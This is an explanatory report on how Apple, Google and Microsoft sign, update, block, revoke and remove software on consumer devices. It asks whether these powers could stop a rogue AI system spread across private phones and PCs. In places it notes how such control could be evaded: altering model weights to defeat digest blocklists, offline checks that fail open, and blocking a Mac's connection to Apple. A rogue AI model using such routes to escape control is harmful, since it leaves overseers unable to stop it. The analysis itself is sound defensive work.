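# Remote update, revocation and removal powers of Apple, Google and Microsoft over consumer devices

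## Why a phone or computer obeys its software maker

On October 19, 2026, Apple began blocking twelve certificates used to verify the identity of websites, because the certificates' private keys had been exposed. Apple devices received the block automatically, with nothing for their owners to install, according to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*.

Apple, Google and Microsoft supply the operating systems on most of the world's phones and personal computers, and each keeps some control over those devices after they are sold. A vendor, in this report, is a company that supplies a device's operating system or app store. Vendors can replace system software, stop an app from opening or delete it, and they mostly use these powers to fix security holes and fight malware. The question here is whether the same powers could stop an AI system that was running on large numbers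 of privately owned phones and computers with nobody in control of it. Unlike a data center operator, which can switch off its own machines, a vendor doesn't own these devices, so it has to work through the software on them, especially the part that checks signatures.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and publishes the public key so that others can check them. With the keys used in real systems, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

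A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows how this works. A developer multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. From the primes she derives two exponents, 3 and 7. If someone raises any whole number below 33 to one of these powers, keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, and then does the same to that remainder with the other power, the result is the original number. She publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the 7 secret.

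To sign an app, she runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short number called a digest. Say the digest is 4. She raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature, which she ships with the app. A phone that receives the app computes the digest itself and gets 4. It then raises the signature, 16, to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The two numbers match, so the phone accepts the app. If someone had added spyware to the file in transit, the digest would have been different, perhaps 9, and the check would have failed.

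Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits because anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the 7. But a long key doesn't help if the owner generates it badly. This seems to have happened at eMudhra, the Indian company whose certificates Apple blocked. According to *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* (Kanchwala, 2026), eMudhra's private keys were weak enough to guess instantly, and the company blamed a flawed "key ceremony" (the formal procedure for generating keys) in April 2025.

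So far the phone has verified only that whoever holds the number 7 signed the app, not who the holder is. A certificate identifies the holder through a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, such as a developer or a website. Certificate authorities, or CAs, issue certificates. A CA checks the applicant's identity or its control of a website, writes the name and the public key into a certificate, and signs it with the CA's own private key.

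The phone confirms that a CA's key is genuine by checking a second certificate, signed by a CA higher up, and continues up the chain until it reaches a root certificate that came with the device or its software. The CAs in between are called "intermediate" CAs. The root has no CA above it, so the phone accepts it because it is on a list of trusted roots. On Apple's devices, Apple writes that list and can edit it later.

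eMudhra lost control of the keys of eight intermediate CAs. Six of them issued certificates for websites, so anyone with those keys could make a certificate that appeared valid for any site at all. Each of the six had two certificates of its own, one leading up to eMudhra's root and the other, by way of a different authority named Sectigo, to an older root. That made twelve. Apple blocked eMudhra's root as well on October 23, but that step alone would have left the Sectigo route open. The other two CAs issued certificates for code signing, which means attaching a signature to software so that a device can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it. Those two mattered less to Apple's customers, because Apple's security frameworks had never accepted them for that purpose. A CA has only as much authority on a device as the device's list gives it.

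### From power-on to a running app

No earlier code can check the first code that runs when a device starts, so engineers put that code, or the key it relies on, where later software can't rewrite it. This built-in code or key is called the root of trust, and all the device's later signature checks depend on it. Each stage of startup checks the signature on the next stage before handing over control. Whose signature is required varies considerably between devices.

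The iPhone is the simplest case because every step, from startup to running an app, depends on Apple's keys. The processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program that Apple builds permanently into the chip along with an Apple public key. The Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system, and normal startup halts if the check fails. iBoot then checks Apple's signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel in turn checks the signature on every app, which must trace back to Apple. Apple signs the apps in its own store. Businesses that install private apps on their employees' phones use a certificate that Apple issued and can withdraw.

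Android splits the decision up. Google writes Android, but on a Samsung phone, Samsung's key determines which copy of Android will start. The manufacturer builds a public key into the device, and the boot loader uses it to check the system software. The phone checks larger portions piece by piece as it reads them. For apps, each developer chooses a signing key and makes the certificate for it, with no certificate authority above them. The phone checks the signature to confirm that the file is intact and that any update uses the same key as the installed version, but this check doesn't establish who the developer is. Google's own control over apps comes mainly from Google Play Protect, a scanner that Google runs from its servers and that comes with most Android phones sold outside China.

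On most Windows PCs, the chain starts with a feature called Secure Boot in the firmware, the software on the computer's main circuit board. The firmware has one list of signers to accept and another of things to refuse. The manufacturer sets up both lists, and nearly every PC maker puts Microsoft's certificates on the first. The firmware checks the Windows boot manager, which checks the loader, which checks the kernel. The kernel then checks drivers, the programs that operate hardware and have very deep access to the machine. New drivers need Microsoft's signature, but by default Windows will run an ordinary program with no signature, perhaps after showing a warning. A Mac is stricter than a PC but less strict than an iPhone. Apple's keys control startup, but the owner can use the settings to open an app that Apple has never examined.

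Some devices also let their owners leave the chain. Most PCs let them switch off Secure Boot or install a different operating system such as Linux. Some Android phones let them unlock the boot loader, after which the phone will start software the manufacturer never signed. Apple offers no such setting on the iPhone.

### Updating, blocking, revoking and removing

These checks give a vendor four powers over a device. Suppose an app that poses as a flashlight and steals passwords is on a million phones.

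The vendor could send an *update*, which is new system software signed by the vendor or manufacturer. It would arrive through an update channel (the servers, keys and device software that deliver changes). An update can change almost anything, including the rules for later checks. Here it might close the hole that lets the flashlight app read passwords, but the app would stay on the device.

*Blocking* is narrower and usually faster. The vendor adds the app to a blocklist of forbidden apps, files or certificates, and the device checks the list before it installs or opens anything. Some blocks apply only at installation, so copies already installed keep working. Vendors can also block by rule, without naming an app. Play Protect does this when someone tries to install an app from a web browser or a messaging service and the app asks for permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Google reported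 that this protection covered more than 2.8 billion Android devices in 185 markets, and that it blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025.

*Revoking* means declaring a certificate, signature or app no longer valid, so that devices refuse it. Revoking a certificate can disable everything that depends on it. If the flashlight's developer had signed ten honest apps under the same certificate, those might stop opening too. A certificate's issuer can revoke it without any vendor's involvement, as eMudhra and Sectigo did in October, but the revocation has no effect on a device that never receives notice of it. Kanchwala reported that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the browser maker Mozilla all added their own blocks.

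The fourth power, *remote removal*, deletes or disables installed software at the vendor's command, and is the only one that acts directly on copies already on the phones. Benton's *Google as Benevolent Dictator Yanks Smartphone Apps With Kill Switch*, an abstract from before the release of Windows 8 in 2012, described these "kill switches" as standard on iPhones and Android handsets and coming to Windows. The companies then had no duty to disclose when they used them. Eric Goldman, who directed the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University, warned that a hacker could use the same mechanism to spread a virus, or a government could use it to suppress speech.

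Delisting an app takes it out of the store without affecting phones that already have it, so it is none of these four. New users can't find the flashlight app there, but the million installed copies still carry a valid signature and still open. News that a vendor has "pulled" or even "removed" an app often refers only to delisting.

The eMudhra case also shows that a blocklist affects only the software that checks it. Apple's change took effect in Safari, Mail and apps that use Apple's networking and security frameworks. But programmers on a Mac often fetch files and code with command-line tools such as curl and git, and some versions of these tools look up certificates in a separate file. Apple warned that those versions could still accept the bad certificates until a future software update, unless the owner edited the file by hand.

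### How many devices there are

Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026. Its next record announcement, on November 2, claimed an all-time high across all its major product categories but gave no number (Apple, 2026). The latest official count for Windows is more than 1.6 billion monthly active devices, which chief executive Satya Nadella gave investors on April 29, 2026, according to Microsoft's (2026) transcript. The Android figure is older. Google's *The Android Show* (2025) reported more than 3 billion active devices in over 190 countries on May 13, 2025.

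These figures add up to at least 7.1 billion devices, but the sum is rough. Their dates differ by almost a year, and the companies don't all define "active" the same way. Apple's figure also includes products such as watches, which are of little use for running a large AI model. Some active devices may not respond to a vendor's command, for example because they are too old to receive updates.

### What it takes to run an AI model

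An AI model that writes text or code is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. To run the model, a device needs a program that does arithmetic with the parameters, enough memory to hold them, and a processor that can do the arithmetic at a tolerable speed. Memory usually runs out first. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which a good recent phone can hold in memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at the same precision, far more memory than any phone or ordinary laptop has.

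Speed also depends on how fast the device can read its memory. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the processor has to read all the model's parameters, or only a portion of them in some designs. If a phone can read 60 gigabytes per second from memory, a 4-gigabyte model that uses all its parameters for each token will produce at most 15 tokens per second.

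*Rogue AI* here means an AI system operating outside the control of any person or organization, such as one that had copied itself onto strangers' computers and that nobody could direct or recall. Developers keep many of the strongest models on their own servers, but some release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Someone who uses an open-weight model to write spam is misusing it, but the model is not rogue, because that person is still in control and can stop.

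Such a system is awkward for a vendor to control because its parameters are data. An app can download them after installation, as it would a film, and the startup chain doesn't require them to be signed. If the device checks anything, it checks the program that reads the file. A vendor could put a known model file's digest on a blocklist, but changing one of the model's 8 billion parameters would give the file a new digest and leave the model working almost as before.

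## Sending out operating system updates and making devices install them

A vendor that can't block a model file by its digest can still change the operating system that the model runs on. Apple could, for example, release a version of iOS that limits each app to 3 gigabytes of memory. Apps could then no longer load a whole 4-gigabyte model into memory, but some legitimate games and video editors would probably break too. The limit would apply only to iPhones that had installed the new version, so its effect would depend largely on how much control owners have over updates.

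### What makes an update forced

Here, an update is *forced* if a device that stays online and in working order will eventually install it, and no setting or prompt from the vendor lets the owner refuse it permanently. An update that installs itself is *automatic* but not forced if the owner can switch it off. An update that the owner can delay for five weeks at most is still forced. Staying offline or wiping the device to install Linux doesn't count as refusing, because in both cases the vendor can no longer update the device.

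Employers can force updates on the phones and PCs they manage, including updates that the vendor leaves optional for everyone else. The rest of this section mostly covers devices that only their owners manage.

Devices download operating system updates themselves, although vendors often talk about "pushing" them. According to Apple's deployment guide for organizations, the device always opens the connection to Apple's update servers. Android phones and Windows PCs also download their own updates. Devices may not download a fix until weeks after the vendor publishes it.

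### From Apple's servers to a running iPhone

Apple beta-tests a new version of iOS with volunteers, then releases it to the public in stages, starting with a small share of devices and widening the release if nothing breaks. It first offers the update to people who look for it in Settings. In an email to a customer published by 9to5Mac (2022), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that one to four weeks later Apple begins notifying everyone else and installing the update on phones with automatic updates turned on. Apple uses that time to collect feedback from people who installed the update early.

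Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how a phone must get Apple's permission, specific to that phone, before it can install an operating system update. Suppose a phone whose chip has the serial number 5501 is about to install iOS 26.6. (Real chip numbers are much longer.) The phone sends Apple's authorization server digests of the parts to be installed, including the startup program iBoot, the kernel and the system image. It also sends its chip number and a newly generated random number, say 82. The server checks the digests against a list of versions that Apple currently permits. If it finds them, it adds the chip number, signs the result and sends it back.

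At startup, the phone checks that Apple signed this software for this chip. If someone copies the whole package to another phone, the check fails because the chip is different. Saving the server's reply to reinstall the same version later doesn't work either, because the phone will have generated a different random number by then.

This arrangement lets Apple approve or refuse each installation of iOS, and Apple uses it to stop people going back to old versions. In February 2026 it stopped allowing installations of iOS 26.2 about a week after releasing iOS 26.2.1, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.2.1* (2026). It did the same to iOS 26.4.2 roughly a week after iOS 26.5 came out, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.5 won’t let users downgrade to prior update any longer*. The block keeps an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known security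 flaw, but it also keeps an owner from undoing an update she regrets unless she acts within the first week or so. On a Mac, the block applies under the "Full Security" setting, which the owner can lower.

Apple can't disable an old version of iOS on phones that already run it just by taking it off the list of versions it signs. Each phone keeps the signed permission it received at installation and checks it at startup without contacting Apple.

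The last part of the process protects the installed system. Apple's January 2026 security guide describes a tree of digests that covers the whole system volume, the part of the storage that holds the operating system. The phone computes a digest for each piece of data, then digests of groups of those digests, and so on up to a single value called the seal. Changing even one byte changes the seal. At every startup, the phone compares the seal with the value Apple signed. If they differ, the phone won't start the kernel and prompts the owner to update the software. Only Mac owners can turn this protection off; it is always on for iPhones.

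The owner's files are on a separate volume, which Apple closes off during an update so that the installer can't read or change them. Those files would normally include the parameters of any AI model an app had downloaded, so the installer couldn't find or delete the model. New system software might do so after the restart, but only if Apple wrote it for that purpose.

### What an iPhone owner can refuse

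According to Apple's *Update your iPhone or iPad*, an iPhone with automatic installation on downloads the update and, after notifying the owner, installs it overnight while the phone is charging and connected to Wi-Fi. The battery has to be at 30 percent or more, and the phone needs enough free space. Sometimes the owner has to accept new terms and conditions, and a VPN can keep the phone from contacting the update servers.

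Owners can turn off automatic installation and ignore the notifications for as long as they like. Apple's *Install software updates for iPhone and iPad* says that on an unmanaged device the user controls when to install updates. By the definition above, Apple doesn't force iOS updates on ordinary owners. An employer can set a date by which supervised phones must install a particular update, or hide new updates from employees for up to 90 days.

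Apple does push users toward automatic updates, though. After installing iOS 26.2 in December 2025, some users saw a notice that future updates would install automatically. Tapping "Continue" turned the setting on, and a less conspicuous option left it off. MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) warned that Apple could include the same notice in any update.

Apple can also withhold fixes from people who stay on an older version. The same month, it released iOS 18.7.3 with important security fixes but offered it only to iPhones too old to run iOS 26, as heise online's *iOS 26 Mandatory for Newer iPhones* reported. Everyone else had to install iOS 26, whose new visual design many of them disliked, or go without the fixes. Six Colors (2025) asked Apple whether this was a mistake or a policy but had no answer by publication. Readers had found they could get around the restriction by joining Apple's public beta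 program and choosing the iOS 18 track.

On April 1, 2026, Apple made iOS 18.7.7 available to more devices so that phones with automatic updates on could get protection against web attacks called DarkSword. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026), the fixes had first shipped in 2025. Some phones that needed them had gone without them for months, apparently because their owners had declined a new version of iOS and Apple hadn't offered them the fixes on the old one.

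### Apple's faster route for small fixes

A normal iOS update is slow partly because the phone has to reseal the system volume. Apple has therefore moved the Safari browser, WebKit (the engine that displays web pages) and some other shared code out of that volume and into separate sealed disk images called cryptexes, which a phone can patch one at a time. Apple calls these patches Background Security Improvements. The phone still needs Apple's signature for each patch, but the signed permission for the rest of the system does not change.

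Apple released its first Background Security Improvement to the public on March 17, 2026, according to its *Background Security Improvements by date*. The release fixed a flaw in WebKit. Help Net Security's *Apple starts issuing lightweight security updates between software releases* reports that the flaw could let a malicious page bypass the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. Engadget's *Apple releases its first Background Security Improvement for macOS, iOS and iPadOS* found that an iPhone restarted with the fix in under a minute, while a standard update makes a phone unusable for five to ten minutes. A phone that is plugged in needs only 5 percent battery to install the fix.

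These patches install automatically unless the owner turns them off in the privacy settings, in which case the same fixes arrive with a later software update. The owner can also remove installed patches, but only all at once and with a restart. According to Apple's guide for administrators, an employer can block both choices on the devices it manages.

Each patch comes with an "antipatch" that reverses it, and if a patch causes trouble, Apple can remove it from people's devices through the automatic update system. Apple also publishes a list of apps that seem to crash more often since a patch. Each phone regularly checks the list against its own crash records, and if one of those apps has been crashing significantly more on that phone, the phone offers to remove the patches. Apple learns about this only if the owner has agreed to share analytics.

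Apple has hardly used this route, and in September 2026 it still listed only the March release. This may be partly because the patches are available only for the latest version of each operating system, so a phone one update behind can't get them. They also don't replace the kernel, which starts before the phone loads the cryptexes. The memory limit imagined at the start of this section would probably need a kernel change, so it would have to wait for a normal update.

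### Google's two routes to an Android phone

Google can't send a complete new version of Android to a Samsung phone, because the phone will start only system software that Samsung has signed. Aospbooks, an unofficial guide to Android's code, describes how a fix reaches phones. Google's engineers put the fix into the public Android code, and each phone maker copies it into its own version and builds a full system image. Mobile carriers certify the image before the phones can download it. Before Android 10, the process could take three months for a critical flaw, and some phones never got the fix.

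Makers usually release an update to phones in batches, and many phones install it without interrupting the owner. These phones have room for two copies of the system and write the new version over the copy they aren't using. At the next restart, the phone checks the maker's signature and switches to the new copy. If that copy won't start, the phone goes back to the old one. The maker decides how long the owner can put off the restart, so the limit varies by brand. Google sets this limit only for its Pixel phones.

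In 2019 Google announced Project Mainline, which splits off parts of the operating system so that Google can update them without going through phone makers (Android Developers Blog, 2019). The updates come through the Play Store's servers, much as app updates do. Android 10 came with nine of these parts, called modules, and the Android Open Source Project now lists 28. One module looks up internet addresses, another handles encryption and a third controls which permissions apps get. Another gives apps a standard way to run neural networks on a phone's accelerator chips. If Google crippled that module, some AI apps would slow down, but they could still do the same arithmetic on the main processor.

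The modules fall between the apps and the code specific to the phone's hardware. Google still depends on the phone maker to fix a flaw in the kernel or in the driver for a camera chip.

The phone accepts a new module only if it has the same signer as the version that came with the phone. If an update contains several modules, the phone installs all of them or none, and it can undo them the same way. Installation requires a restart. AT&T tells owners of Samsung phones to open the security settings, choose "Google Play system update" and tap "Restart now". An owner can delay this, but once the modules are ready, the next restart for any reason will usually install them. Some phone makers distribute the modules themselves, so Google doesn't always control the timing even for these updates.

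Google Play services is a program that runs in the background on the phone, and many apps rely on it for things like location, sign-in and payments. Google updates it directly, usually without a restart. According to Google's help page, owners can't uninstall it or force it to stop. It is part of a wider set of "system services", and Google's *Manage system services settings* explains how to remove some of these and manage automatic updates.

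So Google doesn't force every update it sends this way. But if an owner managed to keep Play services out of date, more and more apps would stop working properly, which for most people is about as effective as forcing the update. Google also can't use Play services to replace Android itself, because Play services is a program that runs on top of it.

### Microsoft's monthly updates

Microsoft builds and signs one main Windows update a month and publishes it on the second Tuesday. The update includes the earlier fixes for that version of Windows, so a PC that has missed several months needs only the latest one. About two weeks before, Microsoft usually offers an optional preview of the non-security changes, and the people who install it act as testers. Security fixes mostly skip that stage, because Microsoft doesn't want to reveal a vulnerability before it has a patch ready for everyone.

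A Windows PC checks for updates roughly once a day. It downloads the new files from Microsoft or, to save bandwidth, from other PCs that already have them. Then it verifies the signature, installs what it can in the background and waits for a restart to replace files in use. Windows tries to restart outside "active hours", the hours when the owner normally uses the machine. On a company's PCs, an administrator can set a deadline and a grace period, and once both have passed, Windows restarts no matter what the employee is doing.

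Windows comes closer to forcing updates than iOS does. When Windows 11 launched in 2021, owners could pause updates for up to five weeks, after which the PC had to install the latest ones before they could pause again. Under that rule, the monthly update is forced on PCs with the Home edition. If Microsoft let Home users renew a pause as often as they liked, their updates would be automatic but not forced. Owners of the Pro edition can turn automatic updates off with a policy editor that Home lacks.

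Microsoft supports each yearly version of Windows 11 for 24 months on Home and Pro PCs. When a version nears the end of its support, Microsoft starts moving unmanaged PCs to a newer one automatically, though the owner can choose when to restart or postpone the restart for a while. It did this with version 23H2, whose support ended in November 2025. Microsoft releases these upgrades gradually over months and withholds them from PCs with a driver or program it knows is incompatible. For the move from Windows 10 to Windows 11, however, Microsoft asked owners to agree first.

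If a Windows update goes wrong, the owner can usually uninstall it, but Microsoft can also reverse individual changes remotely through a feature called Known Issue Rollback. For example, if Microsoft rewrites some of its printing code, the monthly update contains both the old and new versions, with a switch that selects the new one. If printers then start producing blank pages, Microsoft changes the switch in a configuration file on its servers. PCs pick up the change, most within about a day, and go back to the old code after their next restart. The owner doesn't have to do anything and may never notice.

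Microsoft doesn't use this method for security fixes, because the old code would contain the vulnerability. The method can only switch between pieces of code that Microsoft has already put on the PC. To stop a program that nobody foresaw, Microsoft would need a new update or one of its malware tools.

### AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and needing a fix

On June 29, 2026, Apple released iOS 26.5.2 with a batch of security fixes that it had planned to include in iOS 26.6. People testing the 26.6 beta already had the fixes, and anyone can compare a beta with the previous version to work out which security holes Apple is closing. AI makes the comparison much faster. Snell (2026), in *Apple brings forward 26.6 security fixes into 26.5.2 update*, pointed out that the first 26.6 beta came out on May 26, so attackers had more than a month to study the fixes while most iPhones remained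 exposed.

Apple gave Reuters the same reason, saying that AI was speeding up the development of hacking tools and that the company had to get fixes to customers sooner after first making them public, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple accelerates security updates in response to AI-powered hacking risks*. Apple had no evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws.

Apple released iOS 26.6 on July 27, 62 days after the first beta. The earlier release of iOS 26.5.2 cut the wait for a fix in that beta to 34 days, but only for people who installed the update straight away. If Apple kept to the schedule that Federighi described in 2022, phones relying on automatic updates would have received the fix between July 6 and July 27. The slowest would still have waited 62 days from the first beta, but without 26.5.2 they would have waited until late August to get the fix in 26.6.

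AI tools are also helping to find the flaws that updates fix. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) lists 37 flaws, and the credits for at least six mention an AI tool. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found one with the company's Claude model, and the credits for three more mention OpenAI's Codex Security. Another mentions GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and one mentions XGPT, from the security company ThreatBook. The list covers flaws that people reported to Apple, but attackers can use such tools to find others without reporting them.

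Apple kept up this pace over the summer, fixing more than 75 flaws on the iPhone and more than 150 on the Mac in its July updates (Hall, 2026, *Apple fixes over 75 security issues with your iPhone*). Apple again credited AI tools in the releases (Mendes, 2026, *Claude, Codex, and other AI tools credited in today’s Apple security releases*). On August 17, it brought fixes forward a second time, now from the iOS 27 betas, according to its security notes for iOS 26.6.1 (Apple, 2026). This looks like a lasting change of practice, although The Next Web's *Apple says it is shipping security updates early* (2026) noted that Apple hadn't said how much earlier fixes would come or which kinds it would bring forward.

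Microsoft's numbers are larger still. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that it credited language models for the volume. Because Windows updates are cumulative, a PC owner can't choose individual Windows fixes from such a batch and has to install the whole package or, while updates are paused, none of it.

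Faster patching could lead people to ignore update notifications because they see too many, and could leave Apple's engineers less time to check whether a fix introduces a new bug (AppleInsider, 2026). The risk of new bugs also affects staged rollouts. A vendor that waits four weeks before updating most phones has a good chance of catching a bad update while it is still on relatively few of them, but the wait also gives attackers four weeks to exploit the flaws the update reveals. Vendors can't simply drop the wait, because they have shipped updates that did serious damage.

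AppleInsider wrote that Apple might eventually make automatic installation the default, or even remove the option to refuse. Removing that option would make iPhone updates forced in the sense used here, and Apple could do it with an ordinary update.

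## Blocking apps and the developers who sign them

A vendor can block a single app without replacing the operating system. Devices already check apps before installing or opening them, so the vendor only has to change the result of the check. It can do this on its server, which devices contact during the check, or in a blocklist it sends them in advance.

### Online checks and blocklists

Suppose that at noon on Monday a vendor blocks a flashlight app that steals passwords. If devices check online, each one sends the vendor an identifier for the app or its certificate when the owner opens the app, then waits for a reply. From noon the reply is "revoked", and the app no longer opens on any phone that checks. If devices instead download a blocklist once a day, a phone that downloaded its copy at 11 a.m. on Monday will keep opening the app until 11 a.m. on Tuesday.

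A blocklist works better than an online check when a phone is offline. The phone can still refuse everything on its last copy of the list, though not later additions. An online check gets no reply, so the vendor has to decide beforehand whether the device should open the app anyway. If it does, the check "fails open", and malware can keep running by cutting the device's connection to the vendor's server. If it doesn't, the check "fails closed", and legitimate apps stop working on planes or whenever the server breaks down. Online checks also give the vendor information about which apps people open and when.

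In practice vendors mix the two methods. They let devices store earlier replies, or let a developer attach a signed approval to the app so that a device can check the approval offline.

### Apple's certificates for private iPhone apps

Apple reviews the apps in its App Store before signing them. In the European Union, where the law requires Apple to allow rival stores, Apple still scans and signs their apps. But private apps that companies sign with an enterprise certificate skip App Store review, as Malwarebytes' *Apple pulls Facebook enterprise certificate* (2019) explains.

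Facebook used its enterprise certificate to give outsiders an app named Facebook Research. Engadget (2019) reported that the company paid teenagers $20 a month in gift cards to use the app, which gave Facebook full access to their phone and web activity. Some users were as young as 13, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019).

Apple revoked the certificate. On January 30, 2019, Facebook's employees found that their iPhone apps for arranging transport, ordering lunch and testing unreleased software had stopped working, because those apps depended on the same certificate. The public Facebook app from the App Store kept working. Apple restored the certificate by January 31.

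Google had distributed a similar data-collecting app, Screenwise Meter, and Apple blocked Google's certificate the same week. Test versions of Gmail, Google Maps and Hangouts stopped working, along with employees' apps for the company bus and cafe, according to Packt Hub. *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019) reported that Apple had restored both companies' access by the morning of February 1.

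Apple wanted to block one app each from Facebook and Google, but revoking their certificates also disabled dozens of harmless apps for a day or so. Both companies had good reason to comply because they needed their certificates back, whereas a criminal could abandon a revoked certificate and try to get another in a different company's name.

### Notarization and Gatekeeper on the Mac

In *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature*, Snell (2026) calls the ability to install software from any source one of the big differences between the Mac and Apple's other devices. By default, though, a Mac checks for Apple's approval even on apps from outside the App Store.

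To get that approval, a developer obtains a Developer ID certificate from Apple and signs the app with it. She then uploads a copy for notarization, in which Apple automatically scans the app for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a "ticket" that records the app's digest. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that enforces notarization, checks for a valid signature and a ticket when someone opens a newly downloaded app. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, the ticket shows only that Apple received a copy and found no known malware in it.

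Each version of an app has its own digest, as the Mac developer Mothers Ruin notes, so Apple can block a single version by revoking its ticket. Apple can also revoke the Developer ID certificate, which can stop everything the developer signed with it.

A Mac that is offline can still open a new app if the developer has attached, or "stapled", the ticket to it. Without a stapled ticket, the Mac may refuse. Flavio Copes' *Staple and verify the ticket* teaches developers to staple tickets so that their apps open even when Apple's servers are unreachable. The software company Decipher Tools had stapled its tickets to the disk images that contained its apps, but some customers still saw a message that Apple couldn't check the app for malicious software. The company suspected that their Macs had failed to reach Apple's servers.

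In code that Apple has published, which a developer quotes in *Programmatically Detected if a Notarization Ticket has been Revoked*, a Mac treats a ticket as revoked if Apple's server specifically reports that it is. If the lookup fails for some other reason, the Mac only logs the error. So without an answer from Apple, the notarization check seems to block an app that Apple has never approved but allow an approved app that Apple has since revoked. Someone could try to keep a revoked app running by blocking the Mac's connection to Apple.

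Macs also seem to store some revocation data locally. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) describes a background task, apparently for checking revocations, that was set to run every three days.

Notarization often lets bad software through. In 2020, Apple at least twice notarized malware disguised as an Adobe Flash installer, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020). In April 2026, The Eclectic Light Company wrote that fraudulent apps were commonly notarized.

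A program called MacSync Stealer got past the scan by downloading its malicious code only after the app had passed Apple's checks. The security company Jamf reported the developer to Apple, which revoked the certificate. But when Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple products, covered the case, Apple hadn't yet added the digests of the malicious files to its revocation list.

### The failure of Apple's checking server in November 2020

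On November 12, 2020, many Macs opened apps very slowly or not at all. The Verge's *Apple responds to privacy concerns over Mac software security process* (2020) reported that the problem seemed to come from Apple's system for checking that software came from trusted sources. When an owner opened an app, macOS checked with an Apple server that the developer's certificate was still valid, and that day the server responded too slowly.

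Macs were supposed to open an app if they could not complete this check. A Mac with no internet connection did so immediately, but a connected Mac could still reach the slow server and kept waiting for a reply. Some owners got their apps working again by disconnecting from the internet.

Many people learned only then that the check existed, although The Eclectic Light Company found that macOS had been running it for more than two years. Critics objected that it gave Apple information about which software people used. Apple replied that the checks had never included a user's Apple ID or the device's identity, and that it had stopped logging the internet addresses sent with them, according to *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020). Apple also said it would encrypt the checks and protect them better against server failures over the next year.

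Apple had also promised a way to opt out, but The Eclectic Light Company reported in March 2023 that Apple had not yet provided one. Apple still says Gatekeeper checks online for known malware and revoked certificates.

This accident gives some idea of the scale of this power. One Apple server delayed apps from many unrelated developers on Macs around the world, though owners could get around the delay within seconds if they thought to disconnect from the internet.

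### Play Protect and Android's new register of developers

Google blocks Android apps mainly through Play Protect, a scanner that checks apps when someone installs them and rescans the phone from time to time. If it finds a harmful app, it can warn the owner, block the installation, or disable a copy already on the phone. It can also delete some apps. Play Protect can recognize some well-known malware offline, but it needs Google's servers for a full check. The owner can turn it off.

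Android developers make their own signing keys, so someone whose malware Google has blocked can change the code, sign it with a new key and try again under another name. Google's developer verification rule is meant to make that harder by requiring developers to identify themselves, even if they never use Google's store.

To comply, a developer normally gives Google a government ID and pays $25. She then registers each app's package name, a unique label such as "com.example.flashlight", and shows that she holds the key that signs the app. Google has installed the Android Developer Verifier service on phones to check new apps against this register. According to Android Authority, Google planned to keep a list of popular verified apps on each phone so that they could be installed offline, and to let app stores pass the phone a signed token proving that an app is registered. The phone has to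 go online to check a less common app that has no token.

Verification checks only the developer's identity. Google states in its *Frequently asked questions* that the process collects no information about what an app contains or does. A registered developer could still distribute malware, and Play Protect would have to detect it.

#### Where the rule applies now

Google's original plan was broader than the rule it has introduced so far. In August 2025, the Android Developers Blog announced that from September 2026, any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand would have to come from a verified developer. Certified devices come with Google's services and, by F-Droid's count, make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026). The rule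 took effect in those countries on September 30, 2026 (Keverenge, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 2026), but it covers only apps from seven participating stores: Google Play and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi.

In early December 2026, someone in Brazil can still download an unregistered app from a website and install it. The rule does not yet cover sideloading, which means installing apps from outside a phone's main store.

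That should change in 2027. Simons (2026) reports in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that Google will begin the worldwide rollout that month, again starting with the seven stores, and extend it to every source of apps over several months. Developers have registered millions of apps since March, and Google says these apps account for more than 99 percent of all Android installs. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the remaining 1 percent matters a great deal to anyone whose app is in it.

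The rule covers phones with Android 7 or later, although one of Google's help pages gives Android 8 as the minimum. Google delivers the change through Play services.

#### How an unregistered app can still get onto a phone

Google has left several ways around the rule. Employers can distribute unregistered apps through their own stores to phones they manage. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying or showing ID. The checks don't run on phones in countries under comprehensive sanctions, because Google can't legally do business with developers there. Anyone with a computer can also install an unregistered app through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool developers use to test apps.

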